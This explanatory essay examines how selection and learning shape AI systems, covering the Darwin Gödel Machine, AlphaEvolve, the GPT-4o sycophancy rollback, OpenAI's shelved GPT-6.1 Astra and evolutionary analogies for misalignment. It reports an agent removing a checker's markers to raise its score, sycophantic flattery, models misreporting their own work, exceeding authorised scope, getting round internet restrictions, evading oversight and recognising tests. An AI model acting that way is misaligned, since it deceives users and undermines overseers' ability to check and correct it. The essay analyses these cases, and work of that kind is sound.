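Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found this kind of gaming more common when the code was visible. But an agent can get past a checker without seeing or understanding it. The comments in the altered code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, and that may be all it was. The lottery favours high scorers as parents whatever the reason for their scores, so it would have spread the change either way.

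### AlphaEvolve and an editable editor

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also combines a language model with selection, but it improves programs that solve a given problem and does not change its own design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool, and AlphaEvolve keeps the pool varied by methods such as evolving separate groups of programs. The user therefore has to build everything that matters into the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards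 valid solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could edit their own code, but not the procedure that turned test results into a suggestion for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor whose agents can edit this procedure too. The researchers tested it on programming and other tasks, such as predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper. Over five runs, the best agents' median accuracy on unseen papers was 71%, compared with 0% when the part that proposes changes was kept in its initial form.

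That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The first agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning to format them. A version of the older system that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. Better evidence comes from moving evolved agents to a new task, grading mathematics solutions. There they were much better than the original agent at producing improved agents, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that proposes changes. The tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

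### Proposal, chance and selection

All three systems propose informed changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases its suggestions on its agents' failures, much as Turing's experimenter would find the cause of a weakness and think of a cure. But the proposer can't reliably predict whether a change will work, and nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code. The proposals fall somewhere between blind and sighted on Simonton's scale. Chance also affects which agents become parents and how the language model words its output.

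Selection acts at two points in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An initial test removes agents that can't edit code, and the random choice of parents favours agents with high scores, so they tend to have more children. In AlphaEvolve, selection acts when the evaluator ranks programs and the better ones become the starting points for new versions.

It's harder to say where learning takes place. No weights change and the parent stays in the archive unchanged, so no agent has learned by the definitions used here. But the lineage has learned in a sense, because experience with failed tasks shaped the code that the child received. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals passed on improvements they had acquired during life.

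### A population after its environment changes

Lo and Zhao compare how quickly a population adapts through selection alone, through inherited learning, and through inherited learning combined with a search among variants. They start from the previous section's model, in which each copy chooses the task with probability f and evaluators reward either the task or the rule. Evaluators reward the task with probability p₀ until some generation, and with probability p from then on.

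Most copies still have f = p₀, which used to be the best value. The rest, a share q of the population, belong to an adapted lineage that already has f = p. The population's growth regret depends only on its average f, so regret can fall either because the adapted lineage spreads or because the other lineage changes its behaviour.

Under selection alone, neither lineage changes. The adapted lineage's average advantage in growth per generation, measured in logarithms, is

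Δ = p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

The other lineage's share eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−Δt), where t is the number of generations, and so does the distance between the population's average f and p. Near the best value, regret is proportional to the square of this distance, so it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2Δt). Lo and Zhao call 2Δ the long-run rate.

With inherited learning, the other lineage moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance towards p in each generation and passes on the result. Each generation multiplies the distance by 1 − λ, which gives a long-run rate of −2 log(1 − λ).

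With search, the lineage first produces n variants. Each variant covers a random fraction of the remaining distance to p, drawn uniformly between 0 and ρ, where ρ is smaller for harder problems. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to p, and learning starts from that variant. Search adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

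Suppose evaluators used to reward the task 90% of the time and now reward it 60% of the time. Then Δ is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The last column of the table shows how much of the remaining regret, in the long run, disappears each generation. The rows with search use ρ = 0.5.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Regret removed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.62 | 46% |
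| Learning, λ = 0.1 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Learning, λ = 0.3 | 0.71 | 51% |
| Learning, λ = 0.1, with 1 variant | 0.82 | 56% |
| Learning, λ = 0.1, with 10 variants | 1.43 | 76% |

Learning has a higher long-run rate than selection only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.27 here. Each extra variant raises the rate by less than the one before, and with ρ = 0.5 no number of variants can raise it above 1.60. If each variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest policy at λ = 0.1 is nine variants when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. The cheapest policy therefore uses fewer variants on harder problems.

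### How slow learning weakens selection

Selection continues when the lineages learn, but its rate doesn't add to the rate of learning, because learning removes the differences on which selection acts. With λ = 0.1, the adapted lineage starts with a growth advantage of 0.31 per generation. After ten generations, the other lineage chooses the task about 70% of the time, and the advantage has fallen to 0.025. Summed over all generations, the advantage is only about 1.3, so the adapted lineage typically grows about fourfold relative to the other and then stops gaining. Without learning, it would have kept gaining until it made up almost the whole population.

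A mechanism with a lower long-run rate can still adapt faster, though, because selection has little effect until the adapted lineage becomes common. A lineage that starts at one in a million takes about 44 generations on average to reach half of the population, since log(1,000,000)/0.31 is about 44. Each further tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about seven generations. Selection takes between 50 and 56 generations on average to reduce regret to 1% of its initial value, while learning with λ = 0.1 takes 20, despite its much lower long-run rate. Selection typically catches up only after about 67 generations, when less than a millionth of the original regret remains and the difference between the two hardly matters.

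Slow learning can be worse than none. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the probability of a reward for the task rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 was already adapted. Selection alone reduced regret to 1% in an average of 145 generations. With learning added, this took 22 generations at λ = 0.1 but 223 at the slower rate of λ = 0.01. At the slower rate, learning could not solve the problem quickly by itself, but it eroded the adapted lineage's advantage before that lineage could take over.

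If the adapted lineage is absent, selection alone never reduces regret, because multiplying a share of zero gives zero. Lo and Zhao leave mutation out of the model, though they note that it could supply the missing behaviour. In practice the starting share also depends on the size of the population. A company with 100,000 copies of an agent has only about a 10% chance of having a variant that occurs once in a million copies. Learning avoids this problem in the model because every copy can move towards the new best value.

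### Learning that guides selection without being inherited

Learning can speed up evolution even when offspring inherit none of what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect. Lo and Zhao cite the example of a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which used the model described earlier, where only one string of 20 digits is successful.

Suppose each individual makes 100 attempts during its life, and in each attempt every digit of its inherited string has a one-in-twenty chance of flipping. An individual whose string has one wrong digit has about an 85% chance of hitting the target at least once. With two wrong digits the chance is about 9%, and with three it is about 0.5%. Without these attempts all three would fail equally, so learning lets selection favour strings that are closer to the target.

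With inherited learning, the children would start at the target instead of finding it again. The chatbot that corrects itself during a conversation and then forgets would be an example of inherited learning if engineers saved its corrections in its weights or code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can combine the Baldwin effect with inherited learning. An agent that makes several attempts at a programming task may find a good solution, score higher and therefore have more children. The children inherit the routine for making several attempts, which an earlier agent wrote into the code, but not the solution.

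### When the evaluator has the wrong target

So far the evaluator has kept the variant closest to p. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with a different target, p̃, which guides both search and learning, while rewards from the real environment still determine how fast each lineage grows. The searching lineage approaches p̃ exactly as fast as it would have approached p, and faster with more variants. Its true regret does not go to zero, even though its regret as measured by the evaluator does.

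Suppose the best value in the example is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.7. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a lineage that starts at 0.9 typically covers 99% of the distance to 0.7 in about 11 generations with one variant, and in six or seven with ten. Even with this faulty evaluator, its true regret falls from 0.31 to about 0.023 and stays there. A target of 0.95 would instead increase the regret to 0.56. With a target of 0.5, the lineage would pass through 0.6 on the way, so its true performance would improve and then decline, as with the over-optimised reward models.

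Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because the adapted lineage stays at 0.6 and keeps its advantage. The long-run correction rate is twice the remaining regret, or about 0.045 here. If the adapted lineage starts at one in a million, it needs roughly 600 generations to reach half of the population, but about 16,000 if the evaluator's target is 0.62. Lo and Zhao emphasise how slow this can be, but the errors that take longest to correct also reduce growth the least. A lineage at 0.62 loses less than 0.1% of its growth per generation.

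The correction depends on two conditions that an AI project may not meet. First, the adapted lineage must still exist, so the correction can't happen if a company has replaced every copy with the version its evaluator scores highest. Second, something other than the evaluator must decide which lineages grow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same scores identified improvements and chose parents, so there was no selection on real outcomes to catch the agent that removed the markers. The researchers discovered what it had done, but the selection process would have kept favouring it.

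Lo and Zhao present that agent as an illustration of their theorem. It does show that a score can rise without real progress, but the mechanism was different. In the theorem, the evaluator measures behaviour accurately but compares it with the wrong target, whereas the agent's change made the measurement fail.

One possible safeguard is to select on tests that the agents can't see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* with AIDE², a system that made seven successive improvements to its own code in eight days. They report that the gains carried over to tasks the system had never encountered. Hiding a test makes it harder to tailor code to it, but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

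### If some variants move the wrong way

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target and that only the size of the step is uncertain, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that it's a large one, since nearly half of the new agents lost a basic ability and others scored below their parents. Some of the lower scores may have been bad luck on a small number of tasks, but bad luck can't explain all the agents that lost a basic ability.

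The model's rates change if variants are equally likely to move towards p or away from it, by up to half the remaining distance. With one variant, which the lineage has to keep, search adds 0.09 to the long-run rate instead of 0.61. Learning with λ = 0.1 plus this search has a rate of 0.30, less than half the rate for selection alone. With ten variants, search still adds 1.07 instead of 1.22, because at least one variant almost always moves towards p and the evaluator selects it. Moves away from p therefore matter little when there are many variants and an accurate evaluator, but they can remove most of the benefit of search when there are few variants.

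A harder problem for the model is that the program that scores best now is not always the best one to build on. The model misses this because it places all behaviour on a single line, where the variant closest to the target is also the best starting point for later. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always built on the highest scorer did worse than the one that sometimes built on weaker agents, so an agent's current score was an imperfect guide to what its descendants would achieve. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates agents by how productive their whole line of descent is.

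The model also keeps λ and ρ constant over the generations. An agent that becomes better at modifying itself would in effect raise one or both, so adaptation would speed up. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers weak evidence that this can happen, since a larger share of the new agents worked when later agents could write the changes than when the first agent wrote them all.

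## Two withdrawn models: a GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Darwin Gödel Machine could go back to an older agent because its archive kept every one that could still edit code. OpenAI did something similar by hand in April 2025, when it returned ChatGPT's users to the previous version of GPT-4o, then the service's main model, within days of moving them to an update. In September 2026 it shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release. Nearly all the evidence about both decisions comes from OpenAI itself, but it is enough to work out roughly where selection and learning played a part.

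The GPT-4o update was sycophantic: it told people what they seemed to want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that sycophantic answers can exploit quirks in the people judging them and so seem better than they are. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger.

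### How the update was trained

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a programmer who had called the April post "relatively thin", compared the May post to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers train a base model on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then apply reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data.

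OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not give the signals' weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the reward and users' ratings the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, and training makes it more likely. If engineers then add a signal that agrees with users' ratings and reduces the primary signal's share to 70%, the frank answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. A second such signal reduces the share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

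In this example, engineers who tried either new signal alone would have seen no harm. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them into one model, so some selection among adjustments happens before the final round of learning. OpenAI says that each change in the April update had looked beneficial by itself.

The two posts explain the problem slightly differently. In the April post, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the May post, it points to several changes, each of which "may have played a part", and calls this an early assessment. Neither post reports retraining the model with one change left out. The public record therefore shows that training produced the sycophantic version, but not which change was responsible.

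### Why the tests favoured it

OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the combined model. The model generally did well on offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), including those on behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users, rather than harm to well-meaning people whom a chatbot encourages in bad decisions.

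The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' ratings and patterns of use, and looks at which answer people prefer when they see two side by side. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then selected it partly on the same ratings in the trial. A model trained to earn more of them should do so in the trial whether or not its answers have improved.

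A bigger trial would not have fixed that, but a small one can also miss rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, it would harm 5,000 people a week, but a week's trial on 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no such case. Even a case that did turn up might have counted in the update's favour, since someone who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. OpenAI concedes in its April post that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

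Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the figures, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to give testers' impressions more weight.

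That seems sensible, but one episode can't show how reliable the testers' impressions are. If they find most updates slightly off, including ones that turn out well, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had raised such doubts before.

### Four days in April

OpenAI changed what users received in three different ways within a week.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What changed |
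|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update | Users moved to new weights |
| Late on 27 April | Edited the system prompt | The instructions, with the same weights |
| From 28 April, over about 24 hours | Rolled back the update | Users moved to the earlier weights |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to OpenAI, editing it quickly removed much of the harm, without retraining or replacing the model. The improvement came from neither learning nor selection, though someone who counted flattering answers on the Sunday and again on the Monday morning could have mistaken it for either.

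The rollback was selection between two sets of weights, possible only because OpenAI had kept the old ones. It replaced the whole update, so OpenAI also lost any improvements from the update's handling of memory or its fresher data. The earlier version returned with all its faults. OpenAI says that version's answers were more balanced but does not say it was free of sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

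OpenAI learned from the episode, but the model it returned to service did not, since that model's weights dated from before the episode. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let problems of personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when trials look good. It also planned to add a phase in which volunteers would try new versions, and said it would revise its training to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If it did all this, the withdrawn version affected how engineers trained later models and which ones they were willing to release.

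### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback removed one version of GPT-4o and left the name in use. OpenAI removed the model itself from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed objections, but kept it available to software developers for the time being.

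OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This is a poor measure of how many people preferred it, because free users could not choose it and everyone else had to switch from the default model to use it. The objections to the retirement don't show that people wanted sycophancy, because the GPT-4o they missed was not the version withdrawn in April, and a model can have a warm manner without giving bad advice.

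Still, users can favour the behaviour that a developer is trying to remove, and they select for it by staying or leaving. This selection is usually slow. Suppose a flattering chatbot and a frank one start with equal numbers of users, and each month the flattering one keeps 96% of its users while the frank one keeps 94%. After a year the flattering chatbot has about 56% of the remaining users. The same preference takes effect much faster if the company trains on users' ratings, because a single training run can change the model. It takes effect faster still if the company launches whichever version does better in a trial, because that moves everyone at once. OpenAI used both methods for its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

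### Twenty-seven private versions

An A/B test usually compares a candidate with the version already in use. A company can also enter many candidates in a public contest without saying whose they are. Singh and colleagues found 43 private Meta versions on Chatbot Arena, including the 27 mentioned earlier on the overall leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They also found two from Nvidia.

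Meta had fewer than 43 chances at a high overall score, because 16 of the models were on the other leaderboard. The remaining 27 may not all have been candidates for the same release. The researchers identified the models by scraping the site, where the models had code names such as "goose" and "falcon" that don't reveal how they differed.

By the earlier estimate, in which luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions scores about 20 points too high, and the best of two about six. A developer with 27 private versions would therefore have a 14-point advantage over a developer with two, without having built a better model.

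LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the study. It said that a developer who chose to test more versions was not being unfair to the others, and that the best of many versions may have won because it really is better. This reply has some merit, because versions that a company tests separately are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of 27 versions would then score about 28 points above the average version, and on average half of that lead would reflect better quality, with the rest due to luck.

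New votes would remove the luck but not a bias in the voters. OpenAI says its users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. If people who compare two answers also tend to prefer the more agreeable one, a developer who picks the winner of 27 versions is selecting for agreeableness. The developer also learns which changes voters liked and can use them in the next batch, so the 26 losing versions can influence the next model even if they are never released.

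### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests before release. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. The model wrote better than the company's previous models and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas.

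The model had problems with honesty about its own work, since it did not always tell users correctly what it had and hadn't done. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The Reuters story of that day, carried by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, gives the same reasons but takes them from the Journal. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain at greater length. The outlets all rely on one OpenAI executive, so their agreement is little further evidence for what she said. The Journal's report contains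 no test scores, so it doesn't show how large either regression was.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which OpenAI means stopping before the task is done. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. An agent that gives up when a password fails is lazy in this sense, but if it looks for another password, it may be exceeding its authority. Training that rewards finished tasks without checking how the agent finished them could therefore reduce laziness and cause both regressions. This is only a guess about GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regressions.

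The shelving was separate from another decision in the same month, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to the Journal, the company said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. The Journal also reports that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. Selecting which models to release can't prevent such incidents, because it only determines which models reach the public.

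Shelving the new model also did not improve the old one. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had warned could at times evade human oversight. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future GPT-6 models. The base model usually accounts for much of an assistant's cost. So OpenAI withdrew one finished product of that base model, and the lineage could continue.

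### What came next

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The reports of the launch don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

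The version numbers don't help with this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, so the number 6.1 was still in use after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The name GPT-6.2 soon applied to a third model as well. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes a version for everyday conversation that paying ChatGPT users began to receive about a week after the launch.

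GPT-6.2 Astra appears to stay within scope more carefully. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* says that the model may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. But the same guidance tells developers how to make it pause less. Its sample instructions tell the model to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to ask before doing anything destructive. Customers who find the pauses annoying can therefore remove some of the caution without changing the model's weights.

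GPT-6.2 Astra's honesty about its own work is more doubtful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports OpenAI's finding that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the company is investigating why. These omissions resemble one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently doesn't reject every model that does worse than its predecessor on some measure of honesty. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was much better or only slightly better.

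GPT-6.2 Astra's test results are also harder to interpret than GPT-6 Astra's, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Thezvi suspects that tests will become more misleading over time, so that a newer model with the same score as an older one would be worse. If models behave better when they recognise a test, selecting models by test results will favour those that recognise tests most often.

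The omissions could have come from a base model that both Astra versions share, from a training method that OpenAI used on both, or from something new. OpenAI's engineers could narrow down the cause by applying both the old and new training methods to both the old and new base models. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of reports that leave out a known obstacle.

| Source of the fault | Old base, old training | New base, old training | Old base, new training | New base, new training |
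|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new base model | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The new training method | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the two together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In every row, the finished model looks the same and withdrawing it removes the fault from service. Whether the fault returns depends on what the engineers reuse. If the fault is in the base model, any successor built on that base starts out with it, and further training has to correct it. If the fault is in the training method, it would reappear on any base, even if OpenAI had deleted every copy of GPT-6.1 Astra. If only the combination is faulty, as OpenAI suspects of the changes in the GPT-4o update, the engineers can keep either part, but testing each part alone will not reveal the problem with using both.

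## Human evolution as evidence about trained AI

OpenAI presumably never meant to train a model that exceeded its authority, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think developers should expect surprises like this, and far worse ones from more capable systems. They cite human evolution as part of their evidence.

Natural selection kept whichever genes left the most copies. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship, status and children, because wanting those things used to lead to more copies. Few people want to copy their genes for its own sake, and once contraception was available, many used it to have sex without having children. Training also keeps whatever raises a score. A trained AI may therefore come to want things that went along with a high score during training, and may keep pursuing them when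 they no longer go along with one.

Biologists call the quantity in this argument inclusive genetic fitness. It counts the copies of a person's genes that reach later generations, including copies in relatives whom the person has helped.

An obvious objection is that most people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, one of the book's online supplements. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that birth rates are falling. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives longer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents want children but don't much care about DNA. They think an AI that cared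 about kindness only as much as people care about their genes would eventually find its own equivalent of contraception, which would satisfy the AI and be worthless to anyone else.

The book also argues that such outcomes are hard to predict. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the book as claiming that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances, and that nobody could easily have foreseen ice cream or sucralose. Yudkowsky's example is an alien who studies human evolution and predicts that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Someone has since made the dish and described it in a post, *And it was surprisingly good*, so the alien would apparently have been right about the taste but wrong about what people buy.

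This evidence could support the modest conclusion that a trained system does not necessarily want what its training rewarded. It could also support the strong conclusion that very capable AI systems will almost certainly want something else, with disastrous results.

### Genomes and brains

Selection and learning both shaped what people want. Selection changed which genomes were common over thousands of generations, and each brain then learned within a single life. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay that makes the same argument, explains how the two work together. An ape can't foresee that eating fatty food now will help its child survive the winter, but its genes build a brain that finds fatty food rewarding, and the animal learns for itself which prey tastes best. Similarly, people inherit a liking for sugar and fat, and can learn to love ice cream by eating it.

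Learning runs much faster than selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection changes the mix of genomes only slightly in that time. Most animals lose everything they have learned when they die, though their learning can still influence which genomes do well, through the Baldwin effect. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This figure is very rough because it treats one brain update as roughly equivalent to one generation of selection.

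Pope's title refers to the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly widen and its good behaviour fails to carry over. People who predict it often cite the sudden rise of human technology. Pope replies that human abilities took off because nearly everything that brains learned had been lost until culture began to preserve it. AI developers already put most of their computation into one long training run, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

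To apply the human case to AI, one has to decide which of the two processes corresponds to training.

| In the human case | If training is like natural selection | If training is like learning within a life |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient-based training | Engineers' search for good training settings |
| The genome | The weights | The code that runs the training |
| Learning within a life | Whatever the model picks up in use | Gradient-based training |
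| An adult | The model in use | The trained model |

The last column follows *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the dispute by an AI safety researcher who works mainly on how brains learn. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, prefers to compare training to evolution. He notes that a network, unlike a person, has separate phases of training and use, and that its training takes an internet's worth of text. In the online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution might be the better comparison for future systems that do a lot of learning about how to learn. A language model that learns within a conversation already does a little of this, because its slow training produced weights that allow fast learning later.

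### Pope's objection

If training is like learning within a life, contraception and ice cream are not examples of a trained system going wrong in new conditions. Pope argues that people learn throughout their lives, so a hunter-gatherer and a city-dweller are two separate training runs with much the same starting design and different data, rather than one system trained in prehistoric Africa and then deployed in a modern city. We would expect two networks trained on different data to behave differently.

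In a longer essay, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that evolution could influence people's values only through the genome, whereas trainers act on the whole system. Gradient-based training calculates a correction for every weight, including those that hold whatever the network has learned to value. To repeat evolution's failure, Pope says, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, leave human values out of its goals, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares citing evolution as evidence about AI to citing a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a case from which other carmakers would learn nothing about fuel tanks.

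Pope concludes that evolution shouldn't be used even as an illustration. The blogger thezvi replies, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. Pope's standard seems reasonable when the cause of a failure is known and is absent from the new case. But the human case has more than one possible cause. One is that evolution worked through a genome, which AI trainers don't do. Another is that evolution rewarded things that usually, but not always, went with reproduction, and trainers do something very similar.

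### Access to every weight

Trainers reward what they can measure. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the measures included users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI released a flattering model even though it could have changed any of the model's weights. A reward model adds another step between people's judgements and the chatbot.

A perfect reward would not be enough either, as a toy example shows. Suppose a chatbot rates a possible answer as

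rating = w₁h + w₂p

where h is 1 if the answer helps the user and 0 if not, and p is 1 if it pleases the user and 0 if not. In training, every answer happens to do both or neither. The correct rating is 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, so the cost is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its slope is the same for both weights. If both start at 0, gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. The chatbot now rates every training example perfectly, but gives 0.5 to an answer that pleases without helping, the same as to one that helps without pleasing. If w₂ had started at 0.6 by chance, the weights would have ended at 0.2 and 0.8, and the chatbot would have preferred flattery.

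The trainer had access to both weights and made no mistake in the scores, but the examples didn't distinguish helping from pleasing. One more example, an answer that pleases without helping and is correctly rated 0, would move w₂ to 0 and w₁ to 1. This supports Pope, because a trainer can add such an example the same afternoon, while natural selection could have made the correction only through flatterers having fewer children. But the trainer has to think of the example first, and in a real network a correction can have side effects. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on chemistry, its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions shifted sharply in one run.

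Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from evolution, and think the difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that a human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Because the genome has to specify a brain in so little space, natural selection strongly favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and genes for being a good friend were a simple way to achieve that. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Networks have far more room. Llama 3.1, one of their examples, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Gradient descent could therefore store a huge number of patterns of friendly conversation without producing anything friendly.

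This is a guess about why people became honest, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists have no complete theory of it. It also weakens their use of human evolution as evidence about AI. If gradient descent differs so much from natural selection that human kindness is only weak evidence about AI, then human indifference to genes should be weaker evidence too.

### A designer who went away for 100,000 years

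Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to provide detailed lessons about it, and proposes a different analogy. In it, a minor goddess called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tested groups of them in Africa, adjusted the design until they did well, and then left them alone until 2025.

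In this story, Ev stands for the programmers, and human learning stands for the training of an AI. When Ev returns, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video games instead of their surroundings, and taking drugs to change their appetite. They still have the drives she gave them, and nobody has tampered with the genome. But people never wanted genetic fitness as such. Byrnes remarks that if they did, they would be bidding their life savings to become sperm donors. The fact that they didn't want it mattered much more once they could reshape their surroundings.

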